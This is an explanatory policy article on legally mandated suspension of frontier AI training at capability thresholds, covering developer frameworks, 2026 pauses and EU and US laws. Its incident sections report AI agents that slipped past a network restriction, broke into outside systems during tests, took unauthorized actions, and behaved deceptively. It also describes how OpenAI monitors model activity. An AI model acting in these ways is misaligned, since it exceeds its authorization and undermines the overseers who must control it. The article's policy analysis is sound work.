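# Mandatory suspension of AI training at capability thresholds

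## How a legal stop differs from a voluntary pause

A mandatory training suspension is a legal duty to stop training an artificial intelligence (AI) model once it reaches a level of ability that lawmakers or regulators set in advance. The duty would fall on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Some of these developers already stop work on occasion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of ability to safeguards, and OpenAI's includes a promise to halt development in certain cases. A pause under such a policy is voluntary because the developer starts it, sets its terms and ends it. Engineers may do much the same thing under a legal suspension, but the law can require them to stop, and the developer can't decide alone when they restart.

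### What there is to stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Anthropic's system card (a public report on a model's testing) for its early-2026 model Claude Mythos Preview lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. During RL the model often runs code and uses tools, so it acts on computers before it is finished. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international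 scientific assessment. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of the growth in ability that worries people.

During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that they can test, resume training from or set aside. Anthropic tests several and bases its final judgement on both the versions it might release and the trend during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

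Staff usually get a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, and once in internal use it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, before it opened Mythos Preview to widespread internal use in February 2026, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. A law that applied only at release would therefore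 take effect after some of these risks had already emerged.

A developer can stop some training activities while continuing others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on models intended for release and a hold on the company's largest planned RL run, while smaller training runs and tests continued. An order to "stop training" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which activities it covers. Stopping training also leaves the last checkpoint with all its abilities, and staff can keep using it unless the rule covers internal use.

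### Ability, computing power and incidents as triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a rule requires action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each kind of danger it tracks. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the developer must have safeguards in place before release. "Critical" covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic has comparable levels for weapons. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel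 one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2.

Testers can't measure an ability directly; they set tasks and count successes, so their results are uncertain. The trigger is the measured result that activates the rule, and rule-makers may set it below the capability threshold to allow for error. The distance between the two is the safety margin. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests, so it had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff. A company can base a voluntary policy on impressions, but it is much harder to see how a legal duty could rest on them.

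Computing power is easier to measure than capability. It is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps, in a training run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks use capability thresholds while regulators have used computing power as a proxy. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, the European Union's AI Act applies its heavier duties above 10^25 operations, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. These figures determine which models a law covers, but passing them does not oblige anyone to stop. Some proposals for international agreements would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates strict thresholds, above which a treaty would prohibit the activity, from regulated thresholds, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.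 In the four proposals that name a strict limit on total training computation, the limit ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold spread that suggests little agreement about how computation relates to danger.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still makes a serious case for using computing power to trigger a pause. It argues that capability tests cannot catch failures nobody has thought of, whereas a count of operations is objective and allows early intervention. Tests would then be used to adjust the limit over time. But the count tracks ability only loosely. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that more efficient designs and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can deliver similar abilities with fewer operations. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) recommend using computing power as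 a first filter and capability tests as its complement. This approach looks sensible for a suspension, because a limit on computation alone would halt a large harmless model and let a small dangerous one through. Developers whose models exceeded the limit would have to test them, and the results would determine whether training had to stop.

An incident trigger takes effect after something goes wrong, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. It requires no forecast, and part of the reporting system it needs already exists because many regimes require incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours. OpenAI's stop from 20 September to 1 October 2026 was of this kind. According to 日本時事新聞, it followed the discovery that an agent in training had got past a network setting and questioned an outside chatbot. But an incident is weak evidence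 of ability, since a mediocre model can escape if its engineers are careless, and a very capable one may cause no alarm for months if it is well contained.

### Who decides, and who can undo the decision

A discretionary order falls between a voluntary pause and a mandatory suspension. An official may impose the stop, but no threshold triggers it automatically. These three arrangements differ on five questions.

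| | Voluntary pause | Discretionary order | Mandatory suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer, in its own policy | Possibly no one; the official applies a general standard of danger | Lawmakers or a regulator, in advance |
| Who decides that the model has crossed it? | The developer's leaders, usually on staff advice | The official | Whoever the rule names: a regulator, an outside assessor, or the developer using a prescribed test |
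| Does the stop follow automatically? | Only if the developer keeps to its policy | No | Yes, once a result meets the trigger |
| Who may lift it? | The developer | The official, or a court | The regulator or another outside body, never the developer alone |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation, unless some other law applies | A penalty for disobeying the order, but none for training before it | A penalty for training past the trigger, with or without an order |

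OpenAI's framework shows how much control a voluntary pause (the left-hand column) leaves with the developer. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it also writes. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, which senior leadership may approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. There may have been excellent reasons for a rewrite, since most of the text was years old. Still, a developer that can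 change a rule just as it starts to apply is under a different kind of constraint from one that cannot.

Voluntary rules can be close to automatic on a small scale. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. But this rule applies only to a single activity, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

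The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, is the clearest model for the middle column. It would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An official with this power can weigh evidence that no test captures and can choose something milder than a full stop. An account on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's co-sponsor, describes steps from throttling a model to shutting it down completely. The official can also do nothing, whether from ignorance, caution or pressure.

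A mandatory suspension gives up that flexibility for predictability. Any fixed line is arbitrary, as critics often point out. Weil and colleagues reply that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too, yet governments still set speed limits. The comparison is limited, because a speedometer measures speed far better than any existing test measures dangerous ability. The law can make a stop follow automatically from a test result, but people still have to design the test, run it properly and report the result, and discretion removed from the decision to stop can easily reappear in those steps.

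### One model under three arrangements

In this invented example, a company is training a model called Tern. Pretraining is over and RL is in its fifth week. On day 0 the company saves a checkpoint, and overnight a version of it without safeguards tries to break into 20 well-defended test systems with no human help. Experts have set the capability threshold at 10 successes and the trigger at 6, which leaves a safety margin of 4. The previous checkpoint broke into 2 systems. On the morning of day 1, the company learns that the new one broke into 7.

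Under a voluntary policy, the testing team passes the result to the company's safety group and training continues. On day 2 an engineer notices that descriptions of the flaws in two of the test systems had appeared online, so Tern may have remembered them. Without those two systems, the score is 5. The safety group still recommends a pause on day 3, and the leaders agree on day 4. They stop the RL run but let staff keep using the checkpoint for programming. On day 12 a rival releases a strong new model. On day 14 the leaders decide that 5 was the right score, and RL resumes. The company did not have to tell anyone outside about any of this, and its leaders could have refused the pause on day 4 or moved the trigger to 12.

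Suppose an official has the power to order a stop. Days 1 and 2 are the same as before. The company must report incidents, but a test score is not an incident, so it reports nothing. An employee contacts the department on day 5, the official asks for the results on day 6, and the company supplies them on day 9. RL continues throughout, and a checkpoint from day 10 scores 11, which is past the capability threshold itself. The official orders the company to suspend the run on day 13, and it does so on day 14. The thirteen days of training before the suspension broke no rule. The official lifts the order on day 41, satisfied with new safeguards, but a successor could have lifted it on day 15 without any new evidence.

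Under a mandatory suspension, the score of 7 alone requires the company to stop the RL run, keep the checkpoint and tell the regulator on day 1. On day 2 it raises the problem of the leaked flaws, and it may well be right, but the run stays stopped while others investigate. By day 8 an outside assessor has replaced the two compromised systems and repeated the test on the stored checkpoint. If Tern now scores 5, the regulator lifts the suspension on day 9 and the company has lost eight days of work to a faulty test. If it scores 7 again, the run stays stopped until the regulator approves a restart, perhaps on day 41. If the leaders restart the run on day 4, they break the law whatever the assessor later finds.

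The reasonable objection that the test was flawed could arise in all of these versions. Under the mandatory rule, the developer bears the burden of the delay, because its computers sit idle and it loses ground while the dispute is settled. Without that rule, training may continue during the dispute, and the public bears the risk that the first result was correct. The scores are invented, so they are not evidence of how often a model would climb from 7 to 11 in ten days. The mandatory rule can also fail to take effect in time. It would not have stopped training on day 1 if the company had scheduled its test for day 30, or if unskilled testers had gotten Tern to succeed only 5 times.

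### When a published promise becomes partly enforceable

The line between a voluntary pause and a legal stop is less clear than it appears in the table. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and empowering government bodies to check their claims. If a developer's framework commits it to stop training at a stated result and it trains past that result, it has broken the law, and the state can seek a penalty. This changes only the last of the five answers in the table. The developer still chooses the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and decides when to resume.

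How much the state can enforce then depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and EU rules, alongside a Responsible Scaling Policy that it calls voluntary. A regulator may have no way to enforce a promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document. Wording can also limit enforcement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", which is hard to violate because "may" permits the assessment without requiring it.

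Penalizing a company for breaking a precise promise also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one. Weil and colleagues raise a similar concern about whistleblower law, warning that protecting only those who report breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. A legislature can counter this incentive by prescribing what a safety framework must contain. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball defines such a framework as a policy that includes capability thresholds and criteria for pausing training. A developer required to write one could not omit the stopping condition, but it could set the condition so high that no model it plans to build would meet it.

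## What developers' own pause commitments have done

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped some training, mostly after an accident or a management decision. A capability threshold clearly played a part in only one case, involving OpenAI's Astra model.

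### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026

The RSP rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and treated them as conditions for training new models as well as launching them, so training would have to wait if capabilities grew faster than safeguards. Anthropic accepted this when it announced the policy. Version 2.0, from October 2024, specified that if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company did not yet have it, Anthropic would pause any pretraining run producing an equally capable model.

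Anthropic's pledge seems to have worked mainly by making a pause unnecessary. In the post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting it to build filters against dangerous chemical and biological content. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and the post mentions no training run that had to stop. Such a promise ought to work this way, because engineers have a good reason to finish a safeguard when its absence would delay the next model. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell what it would have built without the pledge.

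Anthropic also loosened its own requirements slightly. According to the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026), it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier text had excluded only insiders who were both. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, the month in which the ASL-3 safeguards came into use. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave a sensible reason for the second, which was that rushing tests makes them worse. A regulator might have agreed to both changes, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make them.

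Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in as it learned more. On 10 February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. On 24 February, it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the commitment to hold back training until the required safeguards existed.

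Anthropic's main explanation was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial was finished. Anthropic introduced safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but its uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to act. It had also hoped that governments would step in as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government had not. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels were also beyond the ability of any single company. It cited a report in which RAND, a US research institute, judged that security against the most capable state hackers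 was "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, which it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy splits the earlier commitments into two lists. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. The second matches AI capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic thinks would manage the risk if the whole industry adopted them, but Anthropic does not commit to following this list unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months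 it issues a Risk Report, which must address any gap between its actual safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite argue that a promise the company could not keep was worth little, and that admitting this openly was better than quietly redefining the terms. Critics reply that reports and reviews only gather information and do not prevent Anthropic from training a stronger model. The critics have the stronger argument about stopping training, because after February 2026 no test result was enough on its own to oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's reasons still deserve serious attention from anyone drafting a law. A statute could keep one developer from having to stop alone, at least within one country, but it would still depend on the same ambiguous tests.

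Later versions made smaller changes. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks fit, as any company can. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It took effect on 26 May and was still in force in July.

### OpenAI's halt clause, and what Google DeepMind and Meta promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to Astra, retained a requirement to halt at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

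The word "specified" weakens the halt, because a company can write a specification much faster than it can build what the specification describes. The framework separately requires safeguards during development, which covers the interval, but it allows training to continue under whatever safeguards OpenAI's leaders find sufficient. For self-improvement, the halt might also come late. One of the two signs of Critical ability is that a model delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, and by then the acceleration would be well under way. The other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, should appear earlier.

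OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. It gave no sign of using the clause for Astra. A less visible provision may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, so a rival's conduct can affect the outcome without anyone invoking the clause.

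In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards for training and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of the whole rulebook.

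Google DeepMind has mainly promised safeguards rather than pauses. Google DeepMind (2025) commits to applying them before a model reaches a "critical capability level" and to determining explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in certain domains. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 did commit the company to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, if the company had no way to reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this condition hard to meet, because a developer can point to a rival's product with similar abilities.

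### Astra, July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A few weeks later, tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might be at the Critical level. The two events were so close together that it is hard to tell which caused each pause. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September give the following sequence.

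| Date | Event | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Response to the break-in | Frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, RL on the latest models intended for release | A restricted way of executing code, fairly quickly; other work case by case |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical ability | Astra activities that did not meet new security controls | Astra activities that met them |
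| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new safeguards | The largest planned RL run; a significant number of other workloads | Smaller training runs; some Astra training and testing |
| 28 August | New requirements in place | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |

OpenAI therefore stopped only some of its training. eWeek wrote in a photo caption that OpenAI was halting "frontier training", which is too broad, since OpenAI had written the day before that some Astra training met its new requirements. The posts don't give the computing power that the paused runs would have used, so an outsider can't tell whether the company stopped most of its training or a small part of it. It is also unclear whether the largest run had begun, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August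 but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run.

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in, and OpenAI described it as time to strengthen the training systems. Separately, the threshold led OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell below the new security standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this pause and the "cannot rule out" finding the day after the company reached that finding. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

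A change in monitoring is the clearest evidence that the threshold itself affected what OpenAI did. The company already required monitoring of RL training and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and separated riskier work from the internet.

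OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (inference is running a model to produce outputs). The estimate leaves out the other calculations in training, so it isn't a share of the company's total computing power, and the figure varies a good deal between workloads. Monitoring is still a substantial recurring expense, and a developer under commercial pressure would have reason to reduce it.

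By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI deserves credit for acting 25 days before it confirmed the designation. A rule that required certainty would have left Astra's training unrestricted during those 25 days.

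What happened to the duty to halt is less clear, because OpenAI did not mention it in any of the three posts. OpenAI may have reasoned that it had already "specified" safeguards by announcing stricter controls on 7 August, and so had met the condition for continuing. The text allows that reading, but it would mean the halt lasted no time. The large RL run was running again four days before OpenAI told the public that Astra was Critical.

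OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release and planned to make Astra available soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI was relying on its other filters and monitors to catch the attempts Astra didn't refuse. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

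### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI's next decision concerned a model's behaviour more than its abilities. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The decision did not commit OpenAI to stop training, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

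In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that one model, Mythos 5, had held on to an initial belief that it was in a simulation, a pattern Anthropic called "motivated reasoning". According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of RL on those models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August. Axios' 2026 article of the same title added that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

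This happened six months after Anthropic removed its pledge, which supports the defenders' view that the company could show restraint without one. But the restraint followed an accident. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed both companies' pauses and urged them to "do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time.

Anthropic's steps in November come closer to that. In September its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model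 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical staff had moved from advancing the models to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

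Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right, but it is unclear how much time Anthropic will actually lose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out that the delay covers only the pretraining of one model, not the company's other research and development. Researchers could recover some of the lost time by using the six weeks to improve the data and design for the run. Amodei also announced the delay on the last day of the month in which the run had been due to start, so outsiders had no chance to examine the decision beforehand.

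The same essay announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei presented this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. The waiting period restricts one kind of internal use but doesn't stop any training, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious fault in a new model before it is used to develop the next one. It seems short for finding subtler faults, given that Anthropic's own biology trial took so long that newer models had overtaken it.

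### How much the commitments changed

Capability thresholds have affected what developers did in at least two cases. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards to satisfy one threshold, and OpenAI restricted and monitored Astra because of another. In both cases the main result was better safeguards, with little or no time spent at a complete stop. Many supporters of thresholds would count that as a success. But it also means no developer has yet shown what happens when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are a year away, and Anthropic changed its policy when it expected that situation.

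The pauses that did stop training had other causes, and in each one the company set the terms as it went along. OpenAI wrote new requirements during its pause, judged for itself that it had met them, and restarted its large run. Anthropic chose which RL was risky enough to suspend and when most of it could resume. Fortune reported that both companies had asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. Such a review can expose a bad decision afterwards, but it is not approval to restart.

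OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended one kind of training while other work continued, moved staff to safety projects, and resumed within weeks. These cases give lawmakers some practical evidence that a short, targeted stop is workable. They provide little evidence about a six-month stop, or one that a company's leaders opposed. It is not yet known how much harm the pauses prevented, because there is no comparable company that continued training without them.

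Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, and he also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", and describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that he hopes to formalize. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his legislative proposals include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when safety and security have not improved to match. For training, this is close to the commitment Anthropic gave up in February, but the law would also apply to its competitors.

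## What existing laws and current bills can stop

Amodei has asked legislators to halt training automatically when a model reaches a stated level of ability, but nothing in force in the European Union or the United States does this. European officials can keep a model off the market, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept something close to a duty to stop development. Most of the pending bills would act at release or after an accident. The few that would restrain development itself would mostly start on a fixed date or on the day they become law, regardless of what a particular model can do.

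In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Legal status | Trigger | What it can stop | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable for these models since August 2026 | A breach, or serious concern about systemic risk | Supply of the model in the EU | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | The developer's own finding that a risk is unacceptable | Development, release and use | Only once the developer makes that finding |
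| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Nothing directly | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | None | Nothing directly | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | None | Nothing directly | No |
| Commerce Department order | Issued June 2026, never published | Officials' concern about ways round a model's safeguards | Access by foreign nationals | No |
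| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release and most use | Only once the developer recognized the risk |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 | Introduced 2025 | Failure to take part in federal testing | Release | Yes, but at no level of ability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | A serious incident outside testing | Operation and access; training not named | No |
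| Senate negotiators' draft | No text public in September 2026 | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Release | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | Enactment, for the pause; superintelligence, for the ban | Advanced AI development | Yes |
| California AB 1 | Introduced December 2026 | A critical safety incident | Whatever an emergency order covers | No |
| California SB 11 | Introduced December 2026 | Enactment | Development of self-improving AI | Apparently |
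| California SB 27: cap and waiting period | Introduced December 2026 | A fixed date; a change to a model's weights | Some research computing; some internal use | Yes, but at no level of ability |
| California SB 27: state limits | Introduced December 2026 | Findings that progress threatens security or control | Research, internal use, perhaps gains in ability | No |

### Europe's control over the market

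The EU's AI Act gives officials more power over these models than any of the American state laws. It presumes that models above its 10^25 threshold carry systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm on a European scale, and requires providers to assess and reduce that risk. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 it can then request that the provider comply with the Act, add safeguards if testing has raised a serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

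The strongest of these measures govern the supply of a model in Europe. A company in California could withdraw its model from Europe and keep training it at home. The Commission's power over the training itself is doubtful. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's duties as starting with the large pretraining run and lasting for the model's whole life. A company that planned to sell the model in Europe would be unwise to rely on the exemption, though one that kept the model for its own staff might have a decent argument that it applies.

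The Code of Practice, published in the same month as the guidelines, comes closer to requiring a stop to training. Developers can sign it to show how they meet the Act's duties. A signatory must define tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do, and decide how much risk it will accept, leaving a safety margin. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this rule.

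Several leading developers already have a formal duty to stop development at a certain level of risk, and an official body can enforce that duty. In practice, the developer writes the tiers, decides what risk is acceptable and judges whether its model has crossed the line. The Code lists withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, but at most implies halting a training run. In the Astra case, OpenAI restarted its large run once it was satisfied with its own new safeguards, and the Code leaves the same kind of judgement to signatories. The Commission could dispute that judgement afterwards, but the run would already be under way.

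### From SB 1047 to three disclosure laws

California came close to a stronger rule in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required a developer to build in a means of "full shutdown" before it started training a very large model. A full shutdown covered the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded, since the developer couldn't switch those off. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use a full shutdown, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

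The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them decide which results would justify doing so. A company could therefore have complied by building a shutdown mechanism and setting a very high bar for using it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any computing threshold used alone.

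SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the computing threshold and dropped the ban on release. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes it as the first American law to define which models it covers by a minimum amount of computing power. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't prescribe what they should do if the review finds the safeguards inadequate.

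*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A legislature could use a definition like this one to trigger a suspension of training, but it would first have to turn "foreseeable and material" into something a tester can measure.

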